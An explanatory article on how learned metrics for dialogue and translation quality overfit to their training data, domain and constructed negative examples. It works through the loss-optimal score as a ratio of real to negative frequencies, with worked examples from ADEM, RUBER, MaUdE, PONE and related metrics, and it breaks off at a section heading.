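# How trained evaluators of generated text overfit to their training data, domain and negative examples

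## What a trained evaluator is and what overfitting means for it

A trained evaluator is a model that learns from examples of good and poor text to give numerical scores to text written by another model. A score might measure how well a chatbot's reply suits a conversation, how faithful a translation is, or whether a summary agrees with its source article. Researchers use these scores to compare systems during development because paying people to rate every output of every version is slow and expensive. The scores are useful only to the extent that they match human judgments of the same text. Trained evaluators often match those judgments well on data that resembles their training data, but much less well on other data. Researchers call this overfitting, a term that covers at least three different faults.

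The *generator* is the system that wrote the text. Its input (a conversation so far, a source sentence or a question) is the *context*, and its output is the *response*. A *reference* is an answer written by a person for the same context, to compare with the response.

### Why researchers began to train evaluators

The older automatic scores involve no training. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, counts how many short word sequences in the response also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of responses that are too short. BLEU-2 counts sequences of up to two words, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four. Measuring word overlap is tolerable for translation because good translations of one sentence tend to share words, but good replies in a conversation can share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which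 a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a model's response agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both are sensible, but the model's response gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

To measure how common the problem is, Liu and colleagues then took 20 contexts from Twitter small talk and 20 from Ubuntu technical support, with five responses to each. They had 25 volunteers rate the responses from 1 to 5, and dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings at 0.14 on Twitter and 0.11 on Ubuntu, neither distinguishable from chance. BLEU-2 correlated at 0.39 on Twitter but only 0.06 on Ubuntu.

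Even the 0.39 was mostly an accident of formatting. Preprocessing had left a speaker marker at the start of every utterance in the data, and BLEU-2 counted these markers as matches. When Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) removed them in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, the figure for BLEU-2 fell to 0.08. So a feature unrelated to quality can produce respectable agreement with human ratings even when the metric has not been trained.

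Liu and colleagues ended by proposing to train a model as the evaluator, either to tell human responses from generated ones or to imitate human ratings. They also noted that learning to judge a conversation might be no easier than learning to hold one.

### Two ways to train an evaluator

A trained evaluator is a function that returns a single number and whose parameters are learned from data. It can be written as s(c, r), where c is the context and r the response, or as s(c, r, g) if it also uses a reference g. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) divides dialogue metrics into referenced and reference-free ones. For overfitting, the source of the training labels matters more than whether the evaluator uses a reference.

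One source is human ratings. ADEM, the evaluator that Lowe and colleagues built, turns the context, response and reference into vectors by means of a neural network that they had already trained to predict the next turn of a conversation. It then computes

s(c, r, g) = (c · Mr + g · Nr − α) / β

where M and N are matrices learned from the ratings, and α and β are constants that bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. The first product is large when the response, after transformation by M, points the same way as the context; the second does the same for the reference. Training picks M and N to minimise the squared difference between score and human rating, summed over the examples, plus a penalty on large parameters. The dataset held 4,104 rated responses to 1,026 Twitter contexts, from two retrieval systems, one neural generator and people. Of these, 2,872 served for training.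 With vectors of 50 dimensions, M and N together contain 5,000 adjustable numbers, more than there were ratings to fit them to, so the penalty and early stopping had real work to do.

On its test set, ADEM correlated with human ratings clearly better than the overlap scores did, at 0.436 against 0.120 for BLEU-2. However, it was trained with squared error, which heavily penalises extreme predictions that are wrong, so its scores cluster towards the middle of the scale.

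The other source of labels is the conversation corpus itself. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, treated the reply that a person actually wrote as a good example and a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the corpus as a poor one, which is called a *random negative*. RUBER has two parts. One compares the response with the reference by the cosine similarity of their word vectors, with no training on quality. The other is a neural scorer of context and response, trained to minimise

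max(0, Δ − s(c, r) + s(c, r⁻))

where r is the real reply, r⁻ the random negative and Δ a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the real reply outscores the random one by at least Δ, and otherwise training pushes the two scores apart. RUBER's final score combines the two parts, for instance by averaging them. On responses from a Chinese retrieval system the average correlated with human ratings at 0.46, close to the 0.49 at which the human raters agreed with one another on average.

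Later evaluators kept this idea but changed the model and the negative examples. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) introduced BERT-RUBER, which represents words with the pretrained language model BERT and is trained to classify pairs as real (1) or random (0). On DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday English conversations, RUBER's original scorer had a correlation of 0.28 and the best BERT version 0.55. Adding the reference comparison lowered the BERT version's correlation to 0.49, whereas Tao and colleagues had found the opposite effect in Chinese. Ghazarian and colleagues suspect that differences in data or language explain this. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MaUdE, which uses no references and a wider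 range of poor examples. Besides random replies, these include real replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated, as well as machine-generated and back-translated replies taken from other contexts.

Training on constructed negatives became common because it needs no ratings. Tao and colleagues had 1,449,218 training samples from a Chinese web forum, roughly five hundred times what ADEM had, and paid no one to rate them. Sinha and colleagues point out that an evaluator like ADEM needs a large new round of annotation for each new dataset. However, a label of 1 means only that somebody wrote this reply to this context, and a 0 means that the reply came from somewhere else or that somebody damaged it. Neither label measures quality, and the score that minimises the loss depends on which negatives the developers chose.

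### How researchers check an evaluator

Whichever way they trained it, researchers test an evaluator by comparing its scores with human judgements, a procedure known as *meta-evaluation*. Suppose two generators, A and B, have written two responses each:

| Response | Generator | Human rating | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 0.9 |

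Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.83. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters, and here it is 0.80. Kendall correlation is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The evaluator misorders only one of the six pairs, responses 2 and 3, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, which is 5 out of 6.

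All of these are *segment-level* figures, computed on single responses. A *system-level* figure averages each generator's scores first. Human raters give A an average of 2 and B an average of 3; the evaluator gives them 0.15 and 0.6. The evaluator ranks the two generators correctly, so its system-level accuracy is 100%, but averaging hides its mistake over responses 2 and 3. With only two generators, the system-level correlation can only be 1 or −1. ADEM shows the same gap on real data, with a segment-level correlation of 0.436 and a system-level correlation of 0.954 over four sources of responses.

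A few outlier systems can greatly inflate an evaluator's correlation with human scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results of WMT, the annual machine translation conference that also ranks translation metrics. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a system-level correlation of 0.92 across 22 systems. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01, so the 0.92 reflected little beyond the metric's ability to spot a terrible system.

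Partly for this reason, WMT moved to comparing systems in pairs. Its system-level measure in 2024, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the confidence with which the human ratings and the metric each place one system above the other, and penalises the difference. This handles near-ties better, but the result still depends on which systems are included. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that metrics sensitive to meaning rank highest if the systems differ mainly in how faithfully they convey the meaning, and metrics sensitive to fluency rank highest if the systems differ mainly in fluency.

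The 2024 WMT task included a metric that was trained on human judgements but deliberately given only the translation, without the source sentence or a reference, so it could not check whether the translation kept the source's meaning. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that it still ranked 6th of 26 metrics for English to German at segment level, by a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties. DiIanni and Deutsch think it mostly measures fluency and style. It drops to 16th under the statistic they propose, which correlates the sizes of score differences between translations of the same sentence. A metric can therefore agree well with human raters without checking whether a translation is accurate, which the raters were also judging.

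### Three faults called overfitting

In the textbook sense, overfitting is *memorisation*. A model with enough parameters can store its training examples, including their noise, and do well on them while failing on new examples from the same source. The standard check is to test the model on data set aside before training. Lowe and colleagues did this with no context appearing in both the training and test sets, and ADEM passed, scoring 0.418 on the validation data and 0.436 on the test data.

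An evaluator can also *fit one corpus, domain or set of generators*. It may learn something true about good responses in Twitter small talk, for example, that does not apply elsewhere. Lowe and colleagues retrained ADEM four times, each time leaving out the responses from one source and testing only on those. The correlation averaged 0.130, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.027. Some of the drop may come from the test, since responses from a single source vary less in quality and are harder to rank. The paper concluded that ADEM generalised to every source but that one. Ryan Lowe was later much more critical on the site ML Retrospectives, calling the generalisation "quite poor" and disclosing that ADEM's scores had not correlated at all with the human ratings in the earlier Twitter study. Language models fine-tuned as judges can have the same problem. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual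 LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model improved its judgements within the training domain and made them worse outside it.

The remaining fault is reliance on a *shortcut*, a feature that separates good from poor examples in the training data but is not itself a measure of quality. ADEM relied on length. Lowe and colleagues found that people tended to rate shorter responses higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating in the test set. Counting words would therefore have predicted the ratings better than BLEU-2 did. They traced the bias to low-paid crowdworkers who wrote the shortest replies that would be accepted, so the good human replies in the data were also short. Resampling the training data to break the link probably did not fully work. A student later tried ADEM on 84 handmade replies and found that the short ones averaged 3.5 whether or not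 they were relevant. *Penalizing Length* (2025) describes growing evidence that learned translation metrics also respond to length in ways unrelated to quality.

Shortcuts and corpus fitting often occur together, but they are separate faults. An evaluator may use sensible features that work only for small talk, and a shortcut such as preferring short replies may work across a dozen corpora because they share the same bias. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where both faults occurred. A classifier for pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did well until it was tested on scans from new hospitals.

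An ordinary held-out split catches memorisation but misses the other two kinds of overfitting. Suppose that half of 1,000 responses are good, that 80% of the good ones are short and 80% of the poor ones are long, and that 200 responses are set aside at random for testing. An evaluator that has memorised the other 800 scores 100% on those and about 50% on the test set, and the gap reveals the memorisation. An evaluator that calls every short response good scores about 80% on both parts, because random splitting puts the same bias into each. An evaluator that judges relevance and is wrong a fifth of the time also scores about 80% on both. The scores of these two evaluators differ only on data where length is unrelated to quality, because the length rule's accuracy falls to 50% there. A random split also misses corpus fitting, because every test item comes from the one corpus on which the evaluator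 works. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers of fake news and sarcasm, which are usually tested on an 80/20 split of a single dataset.

Human ratings do not automatically solve this problem. Ghazarian and colleagues trained their scorer on one part of DailyDialog and a response generator on the other, then measured their 0.55 on the generator's responses, so the whole test used only one corpus. Lowe, who had seen ADEM fail on other data before publication, recalled the reasoning at the time in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*: "what really mattered was that ADEM generalized on the test set, right?"

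These faults are harder to notice because a trained evaluator is a *black box* that returns a score without a reason anyone can check. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to translation metrics that correlate well with human judgement but sometimes behave unexpectedly. With BLEU, one can at least list the word sequences behind a score and see whether they are mostly speaker markers. With ADEM, one can inspect only the entries of M and N, none of which represents relevance or length. If ADEM gives 3.5 to both a short relevant reply and a short irrelevant one, the scores don't show which feature produced them.

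## Why the score depends on the poor examples used in training

Most trained dialogue evaluators learn to separate real replies from poor examples constructed for training, called negatives. The score that best separates them can be derived mathematically. It compares how common a response is among the real replies with how common it is among the negatives, and its formula has no term for quality. If developers use different negatives, the same response to the same context can go from a high score to a low one.

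### The score that minimises the loss

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a real reply r and a negative r⁻ to the same context c, it is

−log s(c, r) − log(1 − s(c, r⁻))

where s lies between 0 and 1. The loss is small when real replies score near 1 and negatives near 0. (Sinha and colleagues print the second term for MaUdE as log(−score), which is undefined for a positive score. The standard form is log(1 − score).)

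Now fix one context. Let p(r|c) be the probability that a real reply to c is r, and q(r|c) the probability that the developers' procedure produces r as a negative for c. With equal numbers of real replies and negatives, the average loss is proportional to

−Σ [ p(r|c) log s(c, r) + q(r|c) log(1 − s(c, r)) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. A flexible enough model can set the score of each response separately, so training can minimise each term on its own. The derivative is zero when p/s = q/(1 − s), which gives

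s*(c, r) = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + q(r|c)).

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved the same result for a discriminator, a model that learns to tell real data from a generator's output.

A response that is three times as common among real replies as among negatives therefore scores 0.75, regardless of its quality. The score also falls as the number of negatives per real reply grows. With K negatives per real reply, the denominator becomes p + Kq, so with 15 negatives the same response scores 3/18, or 0.17.

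Some developers of reward models, which score a language model's output during its training, now openly interpret the score this way. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) starts from the fact that a density ratio between two language models determines the reward up to an additive constant. It describes the reward model as a measure of how far one model's output differs from another's. That is a reasonable aim if the target model is good. An evaluator trained on constructed negatives measures the same kind of difference, but its users usually read the score as a grade of the text's quality.

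### Random negatives and mutual information

With random negatives, the chance of drawing r does not depend on the context, so q(r|c) is p(r), the share of r among all replies in the corpus. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(r|c) gives

s*(c, r) = 1 / (1 + p(r)/p(r|c)) = σ( log [p(r|c)/p(r)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. The logarithm inside the brackets is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of context and response. It is positive if the response is more likely in this context than in general, zero if the context makes no difference, and negative if the response is less likely here than elsewhere.

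This result is older than dialogue evaluators. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) derives it for word2vec, a method that turns words into vectors. The paper credits the connection to Levy and Goldberg (2014). If the negatives are words drawn in proportion to their overall frequency, the product of two word vectors estimates the words' PMI up to a constant.

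*PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) makes PMI the explicit goal of a dialogue metric. It uses a different loss, which is minimized when the model outputs the ratio p/q, and takes the logarithm of that output as the score. On artificial data with a known PMI, its estimates had smaller errors than those of three older estimators in almost all settings. On 375 English responses, its scores also correlated better with human ratings of relevance than those of the other methods compared. This suggests that PMI tracks relevance, which is only one part of quality.

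In practice, PMI depends largely on topic. No corpus is large enough to estimate the probability of each sentence, so a model has to group sentences by their features, and a shared topic is very useful for telling a real reply from a random one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) give an example in *DENSITY*. A speaker waiting for a late bus complains about riding the bus, and a chatbot replies, "Shall I take a bus to get there?" Human raters gave this reply 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but USR-Retrieval, an evaluator trained to tell the next utterance from a random one, gave it 0.97. In another example, the raters gave 1.00 to "Okay. I'll take you there" as a reply to "I need to go to the bank", and USR-Retrieval gave it 0.27. Park and colleagues chose these examples to show the strengths of their own metric, so they illustrate the fault but don't measure how common it is.

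Generic replies get a middling score at best. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that "I don't know" can answer almost anything, so it is hard to guess the question from it. If it makes up 1% of replies to a given context and 1% of replies overall, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.5. A more specific reply that makes up 0.01% here and 0.0001% overall has a ratio of 100 and scores 0.99, although people give it a hundred times less often in this context than the generic one. With 15 random negatives per real reply instead of one, the generic reply would score only 0.06.

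Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed mutual information as an objective to stop chatbots from falling back on "I don't know". Mutual information is less fair as a grade, because "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer.

The definition of PMI does not imply that a response that merely copies the context will score low. Guo and colleagues argue that such a response has low PMI because it adds no new information. But PMI is symmetric, so it also measures how much the response reveals about the context, and a copy reveals all of it. Suppose that people repeat the previous utterance word for word once in 10,000 replies, perhaps because they misheard, and that this utterance makes up one in ten million replies overall. The ratio is then 1,000 and the copy scores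 0.999. A copy would score low only if people repeated an utterance less often than it turns up by chance, and for most sentences that chance is close to zero.

### One set of responses, three sets of negatives

An invented example shows how much the choice of negatives can change a score. Suppose that 94% of real responses are relevant, 5% are on topic but wrong, and 1% are off topic. The developers can use random negatives, *adversarial negatives* (wrong responses written to resemble good ones), or an equal mixture of the two. In each case, 2% of the negatives are *false negatives*, which are relevant responses wrongly labelled as poor.

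| Kind of response | Share of real responses | Share of random negatives | Score | Share of adversarial negatives | Score | Share of mixed negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 94% | 2% | 0.98 | 2% | 0.98 | 2% | 0.98 |
| On topic but wrong | 5% | 2% | 0.71 | 97% | 0.05 | 49.5% | 0.09 |
| Off topic | 1% | 96% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.50 | 48.5% | 0.02 |

Each score is the real share divided by the sum of the real and negative shares. With random negatives, on-topic but wrong responses score 5/(5 + 2), or 0.71, so an evaluator that accepts everything above 0.5 would accept them. They score this high because random sampling rarely produces them, not because they are better than the responses that score 0.05 after adversarial training. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) similarly reports that metrics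 that separate random negatives well lose accuracy on adversarial ones.

An evaluator trained only on adversarial negatives gives off-topic responses a score of 0.50, ten times the score of poor responses that stay on topic. This happens because off-topic responses are equally rare among its good and poor training examples. Training on the mixture gives both kinds of poor response a low score because the mixture contains plenty of both, but it does not ensure a low score for kinds of error that the developers left out.

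Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020) observe in *PONE* that random negatives are too easy to spot, and say that the learned boundary between good and poor replies therefore lies far from the real one. They favour negatives whose BERT vectors resemble that of the real reply. For "I'm an engineer at IBM", a random negative is "Wow. You are really a heavy smoker", and one of theirs is "I used to work as a teacher". Closer negatives probably make the evaluator more useful, but the formula still puts the boundary wherever p equals q. They move the boundary by changing what the evaluator learns to tell apart, and the new boundary is not guaranteed to match the one human raters would draw.

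Mixing in even a few closer negatives changes what the score estimates. When Guo and colleagues trained on real conversations, they drew about 10% of the negatives from the same dialogue and the rest from the whole corpus. A reply that is 1,000 times more likely in this context than in general has a PMI of log 1,000, or 6.9. If the reply is equally likely at every other point in the dialogue, its probability of being drawn as a negative, q, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 times p(r). The ratio then falls from 1,000 to 9.9, and the score from 6.9 to 2.3.

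### Responses that occur in neither set

If a response occurs neither among the real replies nor among the negatives, p and q are both zero, so its term in the loss is zero for any score and the formula gives 0/0. The loss therefore doesn't constrain that response's score, which depends instead on the model's design, its pretraining and what it learned from other responses. The same holds in practice when p and q are tiny but positive, because the training data will contain no examples of the response.

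Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the distributions of real and generated data. Their discriminator only has to judge samples from those two distributions, but a dialogue evaluator has to judge text unlike its training examples. It usually learns from real replies and from randomly chosen replies used as negative examples, both written by people, and then scores responses from a generator. A chatbot stuck in a loop may produce "Not yet yet yet yet", which people don't write in any context.

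Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what can happen. They trained MaUdE once with only damaged replies as negatives, once with only well-formed replies that did not belong to the context, and once with both. Its average scores on their validation data were:

| Response tested | Damaged negatives only | Mismatched negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
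| Random reply | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Real reply with words shuffled | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Real reply with words dropped | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

When the only negatives were damaged replies, training included no random replies, and the evaluator scored them almost as high as real ones. Being well formed had been enough to distinguish real replies from the negatives, and random replies are also well formed. When the only negatives were mismatched replies, training included no shuffled replies. Their scores averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so individual scores covered most of the scale. RUBER, trained the same way, scored shuffled replies higher than intact ones (0.47 versus 0.44).

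The last column gives a rough check on the formula. If half of the negatives are damaged, mismatched replies are half as common among the negatives, so q halves for any well-formed response and the odds s/(1 − s) double. The formula therefore predicts that scores will rise from 0.39 to 0.56 for random replies and from 0.79 to 0.88 for real ones. Sinha and colleagues measured 0.62 and 0.91. The agreement is only suggestive, because the calculation treats average scores as if they belonged to a single response and assumes an even split between the two kinds of negatives.

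People searching for high-scoring text can exploit these regions. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that every metric it tested failed to detect degenerate responses.

### Density estimation as a remedy

Park and colleagues try to fix this with density estimation, which scores a response by how close it lies to real human replies instead of which side of a boundary it falls on. A classifier can assign very high confidence to a response unlike anything in its training data if the response lies far out on the "real" side. Density estimation gives the same response a low score because no real replies lie near it.

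Their method has three steps. They first train a BERT model to pick the real reply to a context out of a set that also contains 15 or 19 random ones, depending on the corpus. An additional contrastive loss pulls the vectors of all real context-response pairs together and pushes them away from those of the negatives. They then run every real pair in the training data through the model, and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the resulting vectors. Finally, they turn the new response and its context into a vector h and compute

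s = −(h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. (In their experiments they used the square root of the distance.) Σ⁻¹ adjusts for spread, so a deviation counts for more in a direction in which real replies hardly vary.

In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues compared the density score with a classifier on replies that repeated words, began with the other speaker's last utterance or contradicted the context. The density score was better at ranking the original answer above these replies, and about as good as the classifier at rejecting random ones. On each of four datasets of 240 to 900 responses, its correlation with human ratings was 0.02 to 0.08 higher than that of the best classifier-based evaluator. The largest gain was on DailyDialog-Zhao, with a Pearson correlation of 0.57 against 0.49.

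Much of that gain depends on the contrastive loss. On DailyDialog-Zhao, the density score was 0.57 with the loss and 0.47 without it, while the same model used as an ordinary classifier reached 0.53 in both cases. On DailyDialog-GRADE, the density score was slightly ahead of the classifier with or without the loss. Density estimation seems to help once training has gathered the real replies into a compact group, and can hurt otherwise.

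The remedy also removes q from only part of the calculation, because the vectors come from a model trained to reject random negatives, and those negatives still influence which features the vectors record. If the vectors record little about whether a reply contradicts the context, no measure of distance between them will recover that information. Closeness to the average human reply is also an imperfect measure of quality, since an apt but unusual answer may lie far from the average. Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same underlying corpora, so their results don't show how well the method works on a new domain. They also note that it may be poorly calibrated among responses that people rate highly, which matters when choosing the best of several decent replies.

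### Limits of the derivation

The formula describes a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data. With finite data, estimates of p/q are worst when the two distributions are far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this a "density chasm" and finds in a one-dimensional toy problem that exponentially more samples reduce the error only linearly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains one cause. If some threshold separates all the samples of one distribution from those of the other, a steeper logistic curve always fits them better, so the estimated ratio grows without limit whatever its true value. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that the loss also becomes flatter around its optimum, so quite different ratios fit almost equally well. Random negatives are usually easy to tell from real replies, so the difference between scores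 of 0.98 and 0.999 probably means little.

Real models are also limited in what they can represent. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell expert text from model-written text using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. A difference that changes none of these features cannot affect its reward. Limiting a model can also be useful. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), which concerns image generators, warns that a discriminator may separate two distributions with few errors by using irrelevant artifacts, yet give no useful estimate of their ratio. It therefore restricts the discriminator to features from a pretrained model.

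The formula does not explain a result from *Relevance in Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2022), which trained an evaluator with "i don't know" as its only negative example. For every other response q is zero, so the formula gives a score of 1 to anything that people ever say in that context, and the evaluator should be nearly useless. But its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of relevance on HUMOD, a dataset of film dialogue, compared with 0.61 for an evaluator trained with random negatives.

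Pretraining seems to be the explanation. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz fitted only a logistic regression, on fixed features that BERT had learned by predicting whether one sentence follows another. That task also uses random sentences as negatives. They added a penalty that pushes most of the regression's weights towards zero, and without it the correlation fell to 0.42. Such a model is too simple to single out one sentence, so it has to rely on a few of BERT's broad features. The negatives that mattered most were probably the ones in BERT's pretraining. The evaluator did follow the formula in one respect, since the loss pushes the score of "i don't know" to zero in every context, even where it is a sensible reply.

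HUMOD is also a favourable test because half of its responses are random human replies. On Topical-Chat, where people and a neural generator wrote the responses, the correlation was only 0.24, and training with random negatives did no better, at 0.21.

Other losses give different optima. Ma and Collins show that a ranking loss, which requires only that the real reply outscore the negatives for the same context, determines the score up to a constant that can differ between contexts. Such scores can rank replies to one question, but a 0.8 in one conversation may not mean the same as a 0.8 in another. The same is true of RUBER's margin loss.

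The formula does not apply to evaluators trained on human ratings, because they have no constructed negatives. With squared error, the best score for a response is the average rating that people would give it, so it reflects quality as the raters see it. But the score again depends on the mix of training examples when the model cannot tell responses apart, because the best it can do is give each one the average rating of all the rated responses it cannot distinguish from it. Suppose that an evaluator detects only length, and that the rated set holds 900 short replies rated 4 and 100 rated 1. Every short reply gets 3.7. With 500 of each, every short reply gets 2.5. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) found that ADEM's scores clustered around a mean of 2.75, with a spread of about 0.34, which fits this pattern.

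## Ways of making poor responses and what each teaches

An evaluator learns to score replies by comparing real ones with negatives, so it may rely on whichever feature most easily separates the two, and that feature depends on how the negatives were made. Early evaluators used randomly drawn sentences or scrambled text as negatives. Developers then wanted negatives that resembled good replies, so they searched the corpus for them, had language models write them, and paid people to write them. Each method removed a cue that had made the task too easy, but most also added a new one.

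### Random and damaged replies

In an example from Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Steven tells Julia that he has proposed to her five times and wants to share his life with her. One random negative for her answer is "Let me first look at your work, how you have done it." An evaluator can easily reject this reply from its topic alone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, used sentence vectors to measure how close replies are in meaning to their contexts. The similarity averaged 0.256 for real replies and 0.078 for random ones.

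Random negatives also have an advantage over those made by most other methods because they are real replies from other conversations. Nothing in their wording reveals their label, so an evaluator can reject them only by comparing them with the context.

Sinha and colleagues made damaged replies for MaUdE that an evaluator can label from the wording alone. If "I have two dogs" becomes "dogs have two I", for example, the evaluator can ignore the context.

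Repetition is the easiest damage to detect. Replies with repeated words received an average score of 0.01 when the negative examples in training were all damaged replies, and 0.44 when they were all replies that did not belong to the context. Dropped words are much harder to detect, even after training on that kind of damage. Scores for replies with dropped words averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so many must have been close to 0 or 1. A likely reason is that dropping a word often does no harm. "I really like it" is still a good answer without "really", but the training data label it as poor.

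### Machine-written replies to other contexts

MaUdE's mismatched negatives also include replies written by a neural generator and back-translations, which are human replies paraphrased by translating them into another language and back. An evaluator may learn a shortcut here, since it can lower its loss by recognising the generator's writing.

The appendix of the MaUdE paper contains evidence that this happened, although Sinha and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms. These are the average scores of MaUdE and of RUBER's scorer when both were trained only on mismatched replies:

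| Response tested | MaUdE | RUBER |
|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Back-translation of the real reply | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Generator's reply to this context | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Random human reply | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Generator's reply to another context | 0.16 | 0.03 |

RUBER gave the generator's replies 0.08 when they were paired with the right context, and gave random human replies 0.30. MaUdE scored the two about equally. The generator may have been weak, so low scores for its replies are not necessarily wrong, but it is hard to see why an unrelated human reply should be as good or better. A simpler explanation is that the generator's replies appeared in the training data only as negative examples. Context still affected MaUdE's scores, which were higher for the generator's replies when they were paired with the right context.

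Sinha and colleagues included back-translations among both the good and the poor examples, using the back-translation of each real reply as a good one, so traces of translation did not predict the label. MaUdE scored the back-translated real replies almost as high as the originals, but RUBER did not, so balancing the labels in this way is not always enough.

Adding damaged replies to the training data did not remove MaUdE's apparent bias against the generator, which is a problem for a metric meant to grade generators. After training on all the kinds of negatives together, MaUdE scored the generator's replies to the right context 0.60 and random human replies 0.62.

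### Closer replies from the corpus

Another approach still uses human replies as the poor responses but chooses them less randomly. Bak and Oh (2020), in *Speaker Sensitive Response Evaluation Model*, build on the observation that one person's utterances resemble each other, especially within one conversation. Their evaluator, SSREM, learns to pick speaker A's real reply out of five candidates. The other four are something else A said in the same conversation, something A said to the same partner, something A said to anyone, and a random utterance by somebody else. Because three of these also come from A, SSREM can't identify the real reply from A's favourite words and usual topics alone.

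Bak and Oh also trained the same model on uniformly random negatives, so their comparison isolates the effect of the negatives unusually well. On generated and retrieved responses to 300 Twitter conversations, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.088 with random negatives and 0.392 with speaker-based ones. On film dialogue, without further training, the correlations were 0.009 and 0.132. The model only averages word vectors, and it had learned almost nothing useful from random negatives. A stronger model might therefore gain less from switching to speaker-based ones.

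SSREM still fails to mark down copied replies. On average, it scored utterances copied from the context 0.01 higher than the real reply, while RUBER scored them 0.07 higher. SSREM's sampling rule excludes utterances already in the context, so no training example directly penalises copying.

To find negatives close to the real reply, PONE, the metric by Lan and colleagues, draws a pool of candidates from the corpus, turns each into a BERT vector, and selects candidate i with probability

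P(i) = exp(cos(v, vᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, vⱼ)/t)

where v is the vector of the real reply, vᵢ that of the candidate, and cos the cosine similarity. The temperature t controls how strongly the method prefers close candidates. If two candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the closer one is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be chosen at t = 0.1, and e⁶, or about 400, times as likely at t = 0.05. Lan and colleagues got the best results with t between these two values.

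PONE also adds good examples. A generator writes five more replies to each context, and the scorer relabels them repeatedly until the labels stop changing. Lan and colleagues tested the two ideas separately against BERT-RUBER on four sets of 100 generated responses. With weighted negatives alone, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose by 0.05, 0.13, 0.04 and less than 0.01. With the extra good examples alone, it rose by 0.06, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 measured on 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.08, so most of these gains could individually be noise. But the extra good examples helped more in all four cases, so the weighted negatives seem to be the weaker part of PONE.

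Gupta and colleagues found even less benefit from a related method that also picks negatives by their similarity to the real reply. It raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.313 to 0.315. Similarity to one real reply is probably the wrong criterion, because a negative can resemble that reply and still share little with the context.

A search engine can also supply poor responses by finding replies that share words with the context. This method is called BM25, after its ranking formula. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the top result is an earlier utterance from the same conversation. Training on such negatives teaches the evaluator to penalise copying, but also to score down any reply that reuses the speaker's words, as many good replies do.

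### Rewriting replies with a language model

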